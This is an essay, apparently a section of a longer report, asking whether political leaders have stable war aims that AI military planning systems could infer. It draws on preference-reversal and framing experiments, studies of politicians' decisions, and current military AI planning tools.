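# Do political leaders hold stable war aims that an AI could learn?

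## What would an AI have to know to know a leader's war aims?

A war aim is the political result a leader wants a war to bring about, such as a quiet border or a new government in the enemy capital. Suppose rebels in a neighbouring country are firing rockets at a president's towns, and the president tells an AI planning system to "restore stability". The system can draft many plans, but it needs a measure of success to rank them, and the instruction fits several: ninety days without rocket fire, the return of the neighbour's ousted government, or a ceasefire that leaves the rebels in charge of the province they hold. A plan can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

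Planning staffs tend to call the war aim the political objective. Military tasks are the jobs that armed forces do to reach it, such as destroying launchers, taking a bridge or blockading a port. In practice people confuse the two. The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 in what it called Operation Epic Fury. Within two weeks Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was reporting more than 5,500 targets hit. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) also quotes him as saying that his forces were "on a path to eliminating Iran's ability to threaten Americans and our friends". The target count measures tasks. The phrase about threats comes closer to an aim, but it leaves open whether an Iran without missiles but with the same rulers would satisfy it. *Centcom Commander Says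 Epic Fury Crippled Iran*, published by the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), reports that Cooper later told a Senate committee his command had achieved its "military objectives" in under 40 days. Even if that is true, it doesn't show whether the president got what he wanted.

### Four reasons a choice can change

Political scientists distinguish what leaders want from what they do. In *Actors and Preferences in International Relations*, Frieden (1999) defined an actor's preferences as a ranking of the outcomes possible in a given setting, and its strategy as the attempt to get as near as it can to the top of that ranking. If a leader launches an offensive to gain territory, the territory is the outcome and the offensive is the strategy. People also say that a president "prefers air strikes", but that is a preference over policies. It depends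 on the president's preference over outcomes, on beliefs about what air strikes would lead to, and on constraints, such as an election or an ally's veto. A constraint is anything that removes an option or gives the president a reason to avoid it other than its result.

A simple model ties these together. A leader faces an option set, the courses of action on the table at the moment of decision. For each course *a*, the leader takes every outcome *o* it might lead to, multiplies the value of that outcome, V(o), by its probability given the course, p(o | a), adds up the results, and subtracts any cost c(a) that the course carries apart from its outcome:

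$$EV(a) = \sum_o p(o \mid a)\,V(o) - c(a)$$

In this model, the leader picks the course with the highest total. V represents the leader's preferences over outcomes, p represents the leader's beliefs, and c and the list of options represent the constraints. The model separates these three things, which a single decision mixes together, but it doesn't assume that presidents actually do this sum.

President Sorel, an invented leader, is fighting rebels across the border. She values a friendly government next door at 100, a quiet border with the rebels still in place at 60, and a long war at 0. Her staff offer her two options. A ground offensive has a 70 percent chance of installing the friendly government and a 30 percent chance of a long war, so its expected value is 70. A ceasefire has a 90 percent chance of a quiet border and a 10 percent chance of a long war, so its expected value is 54.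 She approves the offensive.

A planning system needs to know more than a leader's war aim, in the sense of the outcome the leader ranks first. If Sorel had valued the quiet border at 80, the ceasefire would have scored 72 and she would have chosen it, even though her favourite outcome would have been the same. To choose between a risky plan and a safe one, the system also needs to know how much she values outcomes that fall short of her aim.

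In June Sorel cancels the offensive and signs the ceasefire. One explanation is that her beliefs changed but her aims are the same as in March. Her intelligence chief reports that the rebels have new anti-tank missiles, so she lowers her estimate of the offensive's chance of success to 40 percent. The offensive is now worth 40 points to her, less than the ceasefire's 54.

A constraint could also have changed. If an ally closes the ports the army needs, the offensive is no longer possible. An approaching election could make the offensive less attractive without ruling it out. For example, the political trouble the leader would face over casualties might lower the offensive's score by 20 points, to 50.

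Her preference over outcomes may have changed instead. After a month of visiting shelled towns, she cares much more about ending the shelling and values a quiet border at 85. The ceasefire now scores 76.5, while the offensive still scores 70.

The remaining possibility is that she never had a settled preference. In March a general brought a map and asked her how to get rid of the rebels. In June the foreign minister brought a draft agreement and asked her how to stop the shelling. Both times she gave a sincere answer that suited the question. Psychologists use the term "constructed preference" for a preference that someone forms while answering a question.

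In every case, an observer sees an offensive in March and a ceasefire in June. The record first differs between cases in August, when planners bring Sorel an air campaign that needs no ports. She agrees that it has a 75 percent chance of installing the friendly government and will otherwise lead to a long war.

| What changed between March and June | Offensive | Ceasefire | Air campaign | Her choice in August |
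|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 40 | 54 | 75 | Air campaign |
| Constraints (ports closed) | unavailable | 54 | 75 | Air campaign |
| Preference over outcomes | 70 | 76.5 | 75 | Keeps the ceasefire |
| Nothing settled to change | no fixed value | no fixed value | no fixed value | Depends on who presents it, and how |

A system that mistook closed ports for a change of heart would never propose a campaign that Sorel would have approved. The opposite mistake is worse, because the system would go on preparing a war she no longer wants. More observation can help distinguish these cases. If the ports reopen, Sorel will resume the offensive if only the closure was stopping her, but not if she has lost faith in it. If she has no settled preference, watching her longer only produces more answers without revealing a stable aim. Inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that computes goals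 from behaviour, has to handle all of these cases at once.

Frieden wrote that preferences are part of every explanation but that nobody can observe them directly. His example is Germany in the 1930s, which may have behaved as any state would have in that balance of power, or may have had unusually aggressive goals. Its conduct fits both readings, so a scholar needs some independent idea of what Germany wanted. Frieden found it most satisfying to deduce an actor's preferences from a prior theory, though this is not always possible. Deduction works fairly well for broad claims, such as that governments want to survive, but is much less useful for finding out whether a particular president would settle for a quiet border. Still, one can be too pessimistic, because private papers and the arguments leaders lose in meetings are evidence, though imperfect, of their reasons.

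Frieden added that what counts as a preference in one interaction may be a strategy in a larger one. Sorel might want a friendly government for itself, or as a means to a quiet border or re-election. If it was only a means, software that treated it as an end would keep pursuing it after it had stopped serving her. Frieden advised holding preferences constant within whatever interaction one is studying, which might be a single crisis or sixty years of rivalry. But this is a rule for analysis, and it leaves open whether any actual leader's preferences stay constant for that long.

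In the opening chapter of the same volume, Lake and Powell described the wider method as a set of thought experiments in which the analyst varies an actor's available actions and information, or its preferences and beliefs, and sees what follows. The Sorel table is an exercise of this kind. Lake and Powell also said the method struggles when actors and their surroundings shape each other, because changing the environment would also change the actor. They had slow historical change in mind, and they thought that even such actors still pursue interests and are simply harder to study. The problem is worse if a single briefing can change the actor.

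### Three meanings of "stable"

People who say that a leader's aims are stable, or deny it, may have quite different tests in mind.

One test is to describe the same plan in different words. Sorel passes if she gives the same verdict when the plan "makes 80 of 100 villages safe" as when it "leaves 20 of 100 villages under fire".

Another test is whether a leader's aims stay the same over time. Sorel passes if she ranks the outcomes in June as she did in March, provided she has learned nothing relevant in between. Without that condition, leaders would fail the test whenever they changed their rankings in response to bad news.

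The test of new options is whether Sorel's ranking of the old options stays the same when another appears. If an air campaign becomes possible, she is free to choose it, but she should not switch from the offensive to the ceasefire merely because the air campaign has joined the list. Such a switch does not always mean that her aims are unstable, because a new option can give her information. If her generals suddenly propose evacuating the border towns, she may reasonably conclude that they have lost confidence in the offensive, and in that case her beliefs have changed rather than her aims.

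Passing one test is little evidence that a leader would pass the others. A leader can give the same answer all afternoon, however the question is phrased, and feel differently by the summer. Repeating the same words for years is also weak evidence of a stable aim. "Restore stability" could remain the official goal for a whole war while the outcomes the president would accept changed a great deal. It could also turn out to cover two separate aims the first time an option forced a choice between a quiet border and a friendly government.

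Economists usually assume that people's preferences are stable and don't depend on context. When experiments find people whose preferences aren't like this, a common response is to treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and reconstruct what each person would have wanted if they had reasoned correctly. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticizes this approach for modeling people as rational agents trapped inside a psychological shell, a model with problems in both psychology and philosophy. An engineer who tried to recover Sorel's "real" aim from her conflicting answers would be taking the same approach, and would need a reason to think she had one.

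### Planning tools already in use

The question has practical importance because armed forces are bringing AI into planning. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit awarded Scale AI a contract for Thunderforge, a system to serve the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) reported that the military wanted software to draft operations plans and orders, wargame courses of action and compare their advantages and risks. The first uses were to include campaign development and strategic assessment. By June the Indo-Pacific command was preparing to use the tools in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025).

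The Department of War (2026) went further in its January AI strategy, which includes Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". When the project launched in June, the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* said the network would present options clearly to commanders "within seconds" but does not itself select or strike targets.

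*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, during the Iran campaign through a Palantir platform called the Maven Smart System. Cooper credited the "speed and scale of AI war planning" in remarks quoted in GovCIO Media's *Iran Strikes Showcase American AI, Drone and Cyber Advances*. He was talking about finding and engaging targets, and he has insisted that humans always make the final decision on what to shoot. None of these officials described software that works out what the president wants from a war. The public evidence shows AI speeding up military tasks. Thunderforge's campaign development comes closest to dealing with aims, because comparing two campaigns requires some idea of what a campaign is for.

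In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) draw on published doctrine to set out the planning stages for a system of their own design. The first stage, mission analysis, covers the objectives, constraints and resources. Staff or software then develop feasible courses of action that fit the objectives, test them in wargames, and select the one most likely to accomplish the mission at the least risk. These later stages all rely on the objective from mission analysis, where the proposed system would have a language model interpret the operation plan. If the plan is vague about the political result, the model's interpretation fills the gap.

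AI tools also change the set of options. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) distinguishes systems that improve a commander's picture of the battlefield from systems, such as Thunderforge, that suggest courses of action and so change the decisions available. *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (Delaporte, 2026) reports that AI-assisted wargaming in American military experiments greatly increased the number of options that planners explored. A leader whose preferences stay the same when new options appear can only gain from having more of them, but if a leader's preferences shift, the software that adds the options is also helping to form those preferences.

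### Who supplies the payoffs

The best-known argument for keeping people in this process is Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), which breaks a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction is filling in missing information. Judgment is "the specification of payoffs", or saying what each result would be worth. In the Sorel model, machines would estimate p and people would supply V. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that judgment becomes more valuable as prediction gets cheaper, because decisions need both. They regard defining the utility function, the rule that assigns those worths, as the supreme act of judgment in command, and they include in it both objectives and limits, such as rules of engagement.

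They think some tasks don't need a human at each step. Where someone can state the judgment in advance, as in much of logistics, a machine can apply it to thousands of cases. In strategy and command, they think the data are thin and the judgment is hard, so people keep the advantage and have to judge situations as they arise. Language models have taken over a good deal of planning work since 2020, so the line between the two kinds of task has surely moved. The point about payoffs still holds, because a better forecast of what an offensive will achieve does not establish how much Sorel should want it.

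The argument needs a person who has a judgment to supply. Goldfarb and Lindsay don't take this for granted. They mention psychological obstacles to clear judgment, quarrels between civilians and soldiers, and strained alliances, and in their later journal article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they warn that clear judgment may be missing in war. Software could also bypass their division of labour by predicting the leader's judgment from speeches, memos and past decisions, but only if Sorel's V exists before the software tries to predict it.

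In *Synthesized Command & Control*, a May essay in the trade publication Breaking Defense, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose instead to embed human preferences, such as a commander's intent for an operation, in the software from the start. They argue that a human veto at the end of the process comes too late. By the time the software asks for approval of a strike, it has already positioned forces and ranked targets, and the human can choose only from what is left. Asking for approval at every step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive.

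Their scheme borrows from signal processing and describes an AI system's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f). Low frequencies represent what changes slowly, such as commander's intent, policy constraints and long-range objectives, and high frequencies represent quick reactions to local conditions. A weighting function, W(f), encodes authority and acceptable risk, and applying it to A(f) gives the behaviour the system produces. The weighting preserves the slow components and strengthens or weakens the fast ones as circumstances require.

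Annett and Giordano do not test the idea, and its most important assumption is about which things change slowly and which change quickly. If Sorel's aim changes slowly, the design works as they intend, adapting tactics while keeping the purpose fixed. If her aim changed in June, or formed only when the foreign minister showed her a draft, the same filter would keep the March version despite everything that had happened since. Their case is stronger for a commander's intent, which they name most often, because it covers one operation and an officer writes it down for subordinates to act on. A president's war aim has to last through many operations, and often nobody has written it down in a form that would settle whether the rebels may keep their province.

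## Do people have preferences before a choice is put to them?

Economists and psychologists have long disagreed about whether somebody like Sorel has settled values before anyone asks. *Does the COVID-19 pandemic lockdown affect risk attitudes?* recounts the economists Stigler and Becker's argument that prices, incomes and other circumstances can explain why people consume different things at different times, without assuming that their tastes have changed.

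Many psychologists doubt that people have preferences before a choice is put to them. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic borrows an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Suppose a planning system asks President Sorel how much she values a quiet border. Like the first umpire, she might report a value she already holds, with some error. Like the second, she might report it exactly. Or, like the third, she might form the value as she answers, and Slovic thinks the experiments show that people often do this.

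Most of those experiments use small gambles in which people are told the odds and prizes. Although these gambles look remote from war, they let researchers rule out changed beliefs about what will happen as the reason people change their rankings.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

A safe bet gives a 99 percent chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1 percent chance of losing 1 dollar. A long shot gives a 33 percent chance of winning 16 dollars and a 67 percent chance of losing 2. They pay almost the same on average, 3.95 and 3.94 dollars. People can show which they like better by choosing one, or by naming the lowest price at which they would sell the right to play each. Someone with settled values should rank the bets the same way by either method. Psychologists use the term procedure invariance for the principle that equivalent ways of asking should give the same ranking.

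Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 male undergraduates six pairs of bets, each made up of a safe bet and a long shot. The students chose a bet from each pair and, after about an hour of other work, priced the bets one at a time. They chose the safe bet about half the time, and in 83 percent of those cases they later put a higher price on the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they later put a higher price on the safe bet only 6 percent of the time.

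No money changed hands in that experiment, so Lichtenstein and Slovic ran another in which 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings. Each student made every choice three times. Before the last round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to change their minds. Eleven of the 14 still reversed at least once.

Carelessness doesn't explain this well. Suppose each student has one true ranking of a pair but sometimes misreports it at random, and let *p* be the chance that a student truly prefers the safe bet. We can then estimate *p*(1 − *p*), which cannot exceed 0.25, from how often each of the four possible combinations of answers occurs. Lichtenstein and Slovic's three experiments gave estimates of 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, which random misreporting of a single true ranking cannot produce.

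In an experiment with 49 pairs of bets, the size of the possible loss affected which bet students chose but not the prices they gave, while the size of the prize affected their prices but not their choices. When people price a bet, they seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, usually by too little. A choice between two bets offers no such starting point. One student said that his valuation of the long shot changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

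Someone who prefers one bet but puts a higher price on another can lose money steadily. In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, a student three times chose a bet with a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points over one with an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600. On his last attempt at pricing them, he valued the safe bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550. By his own answers, he should buy the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet, and sell that back for 400. He would then have lost 150 points and hold no bet, and the same trades could be repeated. The experimenters interviewed 11 students whose choices and prices conflicted in this way. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about this "money pump", and two insisted that their original answers were how they felt. The nine who changed their answers may have discovered what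 they really wanted, or they may have got tired of arguing, since the interviewer pressed harder the longer they held out.

One objection to experiments on students is that they have no practice and little to lose. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reports a game played in the balcony of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, with a professional dealer running it. Forty-four people played to the end with their own money, including seven dealers, a mathematician and a sheep rancher. Most chose chips worth 5 or 10 cents, though the unluckiest player lost 82.75 dollars. When the odds were in their favour, players chose the safe bet over the long shot 229 times, and in 185 of those cases they then put a higher price on the long shot.

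| Setting | People | Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary bets, selling prices | 173 students | 83% | 6% |
| Imaginary bets, buying prices | 66 students | 51% | 27% |
| Real play, selling prices | 14 students | 56% | 11% |
| Casino, favourable bets, selling prices | 44 players | 81% | 10% |

The casino game also included bets that players should expect to lose. These test a more ordinary explanation, that people overprice long shots because they are haggling or enjoy the action. With a losing bet, either habit would make a reversal less likely, because a reversal now requires players to underprice the long shot on account of its large possible loss. Yet among players who had chosen the long shot over the safe bet, 76 percent priced it lower than the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic had to drop 30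 percent of the answers on losing bets, mostly because players priced one bet of a pair as a good one and the other as a bad one, so this result is somewhat weaker than the one for winning bets.

### The economists' attempt to remove the effect

Much of economics assumes that people choose according to a fixed ranking. Grether and Plott (1979) saw that the psychologists' results threatened this assumption, and listed 13 ways the psychologists might have gone wrong. One was that participants might have behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. Grether and Plott ran their own version with economists in charge, let people say they were indifferent, and paid some of them according to their answers. Reversals followed 56 percent of safe-bet choices among the 44 students with nothing at stake, and 70 percent among the 46 who played for money.

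Slovic describes how Reilly put the cash on a desk in front of participants and raised the possible losses, which made preference reversals less common but didn't eliminate them. Chu and Chu in 1990, and Cox and Grether a few years later, did eliminate them, using experimental markets in which people faced the same bets repeatedly, saw the results, and paid heavily for inconsistency.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) tested two explanations for reversals. People might have circular preferences, liking A better than B, B better than C and C better than A, or each person might have an orderly ranking that the pricing question distorts. To tell these apart, the researchers offered sums of money that fell between a person's prices for the two bets. Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at 4 dollars and the long shot at 6. She then chooses between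 a certain 5 dollars and each bet. If she takes the long shot over the 5 dollars, and the 5 dollars over the safe bet, her preferences are circular. If she takes the 5 dollars over the long shot, her price of 6 dollars was too high.

Between 40 and 50 percent of responses in this study were reversals, which Slovic calls the usual rate. Only 10 percent of those reversals were circular, with people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The other 90 percent violated procedure invariance, meaning that preferences changed with the method used to elicit them. Nearly two thirds of all reversals came from overpricing the long shot alone. This is better news for economists than Grether and Plott had feared, since most people's choices were at least consistent with one another. But Slovic warns against concluding that choices show true preferences and prices are mistaken, because the experiment shows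 that the two disagree without giving a reason to trust either.

His own explanation is that a feature of an option weighs more when it is in the same units as the answer, so people asked for a price focus on the dollar amounts. When he and two colleagues replaced cash prizes with things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent. Reversals also occur when no risk is involved. When people were offered 1,600 dollars in a year and a half or 2,500 dollars in five years, 74 percent chose the earlier payment, yet 75 percent put a higher price on the later one. Something similar would probably happen if a staff asked Sorel to score each plan by the number of rocket launchers it would destroy. Plans that destroy many launchers would then do better against plans whose merits are harder to count.

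### The same outcomes in other words

The wording test required Sorel to judge two descriptions of one plan alike. The best-known experiment on it is the "Asian disease" problem, which Kahneman and Tversky (1984) discuss in an overview of their work. They told people that an outbreak would probably kill 600. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one in three chance of saving everybody, with a two in three chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent took the certain option. Another group of 155 chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one in three chance that nobody would die and a two in three chance that 600 would. In this group, 78 percent chose the gamble.

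Kahneman and Tversky argue that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point set by the wording, and that each further life saved or lost affects them a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which favours the certain option. Losing 400 feels more than two thirds as bad as losing 600, which favours the gamble.

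Large replications have confirmed the effect but found it to be smaller. Klein and colleagues (2014), in the Many Labs project, repeated the problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found a difference between the groups of about 0.6 standard deviations. That is still large for psychology, but roughly half the original 1.1. A stronger objection is that the two descriptions may not mean the same thing to participants. Mandel (2014) found that most people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case their choices aren't inconsistent. When he wrote "exactly 200", the effect vanished. Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) also clarified the wording but still found the effect, so the question remains open. Either way, a planner can't assume that a leader sees two phrasings as equivalent because the staff do.

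People's choices depend on which options they are offered as well as on the wording. Simonson and Tversky (1992) asked people to choose between a Minolta camera at about 170 dollars and a better one at about 240, and they split evenly. When another group was also offered a still better camera at about 470 dollars, 57 percent chose the middle one and 22 percent the cheapest. This is the compromise effect, in which an option gains share when it falls between two extremes. If buyers arrived with a fixed ranking, adding the expensive camera could draw buyers away from the other two but could not increase the middle one's share. Some buyers may have learned from the options, for instance, that 240 dollars is a moderate price for a camera. The rest had no firm idea of how good a camera they wanted, and could justify choosing the middle one. Similarly, Sorel, wavering between a ceasefire and a limited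 offensive, might settle on the offensive once somebody adds a full invasion to the list.

### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

Leaders who answer many questions consistently may still not be drawing on preferences they already held. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) set out to show that people's answers can be consistent without such preferences. They had 55 business students write down the last two digits of their social security numbers as if they were a price, and say whether they would pay that much for each of six products. Then the students stated the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, those with digits in the top fifth offered $56 on average, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet almost all the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball and the better wine more than the worse one.

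Ariely and his colleagues tested the same idea with unpleasant noises, which have no market price for people to remember. They first asked some students whether they would listen to a noise for 10 cents, and others whether they would listen for 50 cents. They then asked both groups how much money they would need for noises of different lengths. The group that had heard the higher figure kept asking for about 50% more than the other, and both groups sensibly wanted more money for longer noises. The researchers called this "coherent arbitrariness" because the first valuation can be almost any amount, but later ones are consistent with it.

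This result makes it harder to infer goals from behaviour. Suppose an early briefing treats 500 casualties as acceptable in exchange for a friendly government next door. President Sorel may then reject a plan expected to cause 1,000 casualties, readily accept one expected to cause 200, and appear for years to have a precise view of how many casualties a friendly government is worth. If the briefing had said 2,000, she might have been just as consistent around a different figure.

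The size of the effect is still in doubt. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found that arbitrary numbers had only weak effects on what people would pay for ordinary goods. When Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the noise experiment, the effect was around half the original size or less. It seems fair, then, to treat the keyboard result as an upper estimate. But even a modest shift that persists through later answers would show that consistency alone can't prove a prior preference.

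Constructed preferences do not always last. *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2008) reports that people choosing between jobs came to care more about whatever their favoured job offered, and that the change then faded. The minutes of a decisive meeting are therefore odd evidence of the participants' values, because they record those values when they fit the decision best.

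### The case that preferences were there all along

After he and Grether failed to make preference reversals go away, Plott still held that people have stable preferences. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have coherent preferences but an unfamiliar task can hide them. With enough incentive and practice, people work out what they want, and their choices come to reflect it. On this view, psychology experiments observe people before they have had time to get used to the task. Ten years earlier, in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott had granted that direct tests can reject the theory of rational choice, but he defended keeping it because no alternative accomplishes as much.

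The markets in which reversals disappeared are good evidence for his view, and so is a passage by his opponents, Kahneman and Tversky. Sugden (2024) points out in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* that their most famous paper, "Prospect Theory", says people normally correct inconsistent preferences once they notice them. Kahneman and Tversky offered no evidence for this claim, and Sugden suspects they made the concession for tactical reasons.

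Around 2000, Sugden and his colleagues tested Plott's hypothesis by giving people repeated practice with real money, sometimes in markets. Violations of the standard theory often persisted. Kahneman objected to Plott's method of explaining good decisions by true preferences and bad ones by psychological interference, which he compared to a science of vision that explains only illusions. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a sign of distance, and the same habit helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day. Likewise, whatever makes Sorel's answer depend on the question may also affect her answers when they agree.

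Kahneman still thought that people have real preferences in some cases. In letters to Sugden in 2015, he wrote that people often regard one of their conflicting answers as closer to their "true self". His example was a question about whether to buy a theatre ticket after losing either the ticket or the same amount of cash. People who answered the ticket version first often switched to buying when they reached the cash version, while people who answered the cash version first kept the same answer for the ticket version. They seemed to recognise the cash version as the better way to frame the question. But he gave the disease problem as a case where this fails. People who saw that they had answered its two versions differently were dumbfounded, and neither answer felt more like their own. "Preference is gone," he wrote. Sugden was more sceptical, and thought that people's sense of which answer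 is the true one could also depend on the context.

Simonson, who had helped to discover the compromise effect, offered another defence. According to *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on his 2008 article, he argued that researchers had exaggerated how much people construct their preferences, often by using methods that made such effects likely. He held that inherent preferences are common and important, and that some lie dormant. A person can be disposed to love a food before tasting it, and no clever menu will make someone who hates it enjoy the meal. His criticism of the methods has force, since the designers of the betting experiments built their pairs of bets to produce reversals. The most effective pair in 1971 produced them in 40 of 66 students, and other pairs did so in far fewer. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply to Simonson, argues that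 stable preferences are compatible with construction and that the word "inherent" is unclear.

The dispute matters less for an AI planner than it seems to. Sorel may have a real but dormant preference, and it may decide how she feels about the ceasefire a year after she signs it. But she can't report it now, and her past choices don't reveal it, because she has never lived next to a province that the rebels govern.

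### How steady are attitudes to risk?

The strongest data for stable preferences concern whether preferences last. Researchers have measured attitudes to risk more often than any other preference. Frey and colleagues (2017) gave a large group of adults 39 measures of risk-taking, including questionnaires, reports of everyday habits such as smoking, and laboratory tasks with money. They extracted a general factor, a single score for willingness to take risks that the measures share to some degree, much as intelligence tests share one. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that when 109 people took the tests again six months later, the correlation between their old and new scores was 0.85. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept exactly the same place relative to the others. Scores on many individual tasks were far less steady.

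*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 long-running surveys covering 579,114 people and 358 measures of risk preference. It estimated the reliability of each type of measure, meaning the share of the differences between people that isn't random error. Questions about attitude, such as "Are you generally a person who is willing to take risks?", scored 0.61. Reports of how often people do risky things scored 0.60 overall, ranging from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical matters. Tasks in which people choose between gambles scored 0.25. What people say about themselves is therefore a good deal steadier than what they choose in experiments, contrary to the idea that choices are the better guide to preferences.

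Part of the gap comes from the tests. Somebody who answers a general question about risk can draw on a lifetime of memories, while a lottery task records only a few minutes of behaviour, which also depends on skill with numbers. Self-reports may also be steady because people repeat the picture they have of themselves. Different measures also identify different people as risk-takers. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites a rule that two measures of the same thing should correlate at 0.5 or more. Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.17 across all pairs, and about 0.1 or less between measures of different types. The measures' unreliability explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how well pairs agreed, so better instruments of the same kinds probably wouldn't close the gap. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting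 risk-taking frequency* reports that people's general risk preference is also a poor predictor of how often they take risks.

These correlations also measure whether people keep their places in the ranking, which is slightly different from what a planner wants to know. If a whole population became more cautious by the same amount after a disaster, the correlation would still be 1 even though every person had changed. An adviser who knows that Sorel is bolder than most presidents, and always will be, knows something useful about her appetite for gambles, but still doesn't know whether she would accept the rebels in power across the border.

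### Trade-offs that nobody has faced before

Results from bets worth a few dollars may not apply to decisions that put thousands of lives at stake. Larger stakes might make people think harder, and presidents have weeks, staffs and opponents to help them. Within the range that experimenters could afford, though, raising the stakes did little, and Grether and Plott's paid students did worse than their unpaid ones. A particular kind of practice did help.

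Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, studied how preferences settle in a field where people have no established ones. They again used annoying noises, this time varying in loudness, length and the points that listeners earned for putting up with them. Eighty-four students were introduced to the noises in different ways. Some only read descriptions, some heard the noises, some made easy choices in which one noise was plainly the better deal, and some had to trade loudness or length against points and then listen to what they had picked. Each student then made 45 choices among new noises. Preferences settled fastest in the students who had faced real trade-offs. In further experiments, making a choice, and making it repeatedly, also made preferences more stable. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that economists describe experienced consumers fairly well and psychologists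 describe beginners, though they add that nobody starts from a blank slate.

A president deciding on a war is in some ways like an experienced consumer. Sorel has spent decades making political bargains, and she probably knew long before March that she hated seeing her towns shelled and distrusted the rebels. But she has probably seldom had to decide how many soldiers' lives the friendly government is worth, or how many more months of rocket fire she would bear to keep the rebels out of the province. She can't learn by making such trades 45 times and living with the results of each. They are also trades in lives, like the one for which Kahneman's respondents had no answer of their own. Political experience may make up for some of this, which experiments on politicians can test. The laboratory evidence gives little reason to expect that she has settled on these exchange rates before somebody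 asks.

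## Do political leaders know what they want before they see the options?

Politicians' work often requires them to choose between unwelcome outcomes. If that kind of practice settles people's preferences, serving politicians should be harder to sway than the students in the betting experiments. Several teams of political scientists have given politicians the same sort of test.

### Serving politicians take the tests

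In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave decision problems to members of parliament and citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. One was the disease problem, a choice between a certain result and a gamble. Of the 154 MPs who answered, 41 percent took the gamble when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 80 percent when they were described as deaths. Among 1,557 citizens, the figures were 36 and 71 percent. The *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* reports that comparing the MPs only with citizens of similar age and sex made little difference.

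Each MP saw only one wording, so we can't tell which of them would have changed their answer. But the 39-point gap implies that at least about four in ten would have chosen differently had they seen the other version. The rest may have held a firm view, and a president could belong to either group.

In 2015 Sheffer and his colleagues asked 382 MPs about a government loan programme that had cost 500 million dollars and recovered less than planned. The department in charge wanted another 100 million to recover the rest. Eighty-four percent of the MPs agreed, against 71 percent of citizens, and the researchers concluded that politicians are more inclined to keep spending because of past losses. That may be right, but one would then expect a bigger loss to make MPs keener to continue, and it did not. When the shortfall was 200 million, 81 percent agreed, compared with 86 percent when it was 50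 million. Perhaps politicians have more faith in government programmes. The same article reports that politicians are more likely than citizens to stick with the plan already in place, but the gap was 67 to 64 percent, well within the margin of error.

Politicians answered more consistently than citizens on one test. The researchers offered both groups a choice between a community centre worth 10 million dollars soon and a larger sum after two years, which they raised step by step from 11 to 25 million. Anyone who would wait for 12 million should also wait for 14 million. About half the citizens gave inconsistent answers, compared with 30 percent of the MPs.

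Dutch experiments also suggest that politicians are somewhat steadier than other people. Linde and Vis (2017), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, found that Dutch MPs departed from expected-value reasoning in the same directions as other people, but by less. The MPs seemed to judge losses more by votes than by policy, which matters when inferring a war aim from a politician's caution. An older experiment, *How politicians make decisions under risk*, also found politicians closer to the rational model than students were.

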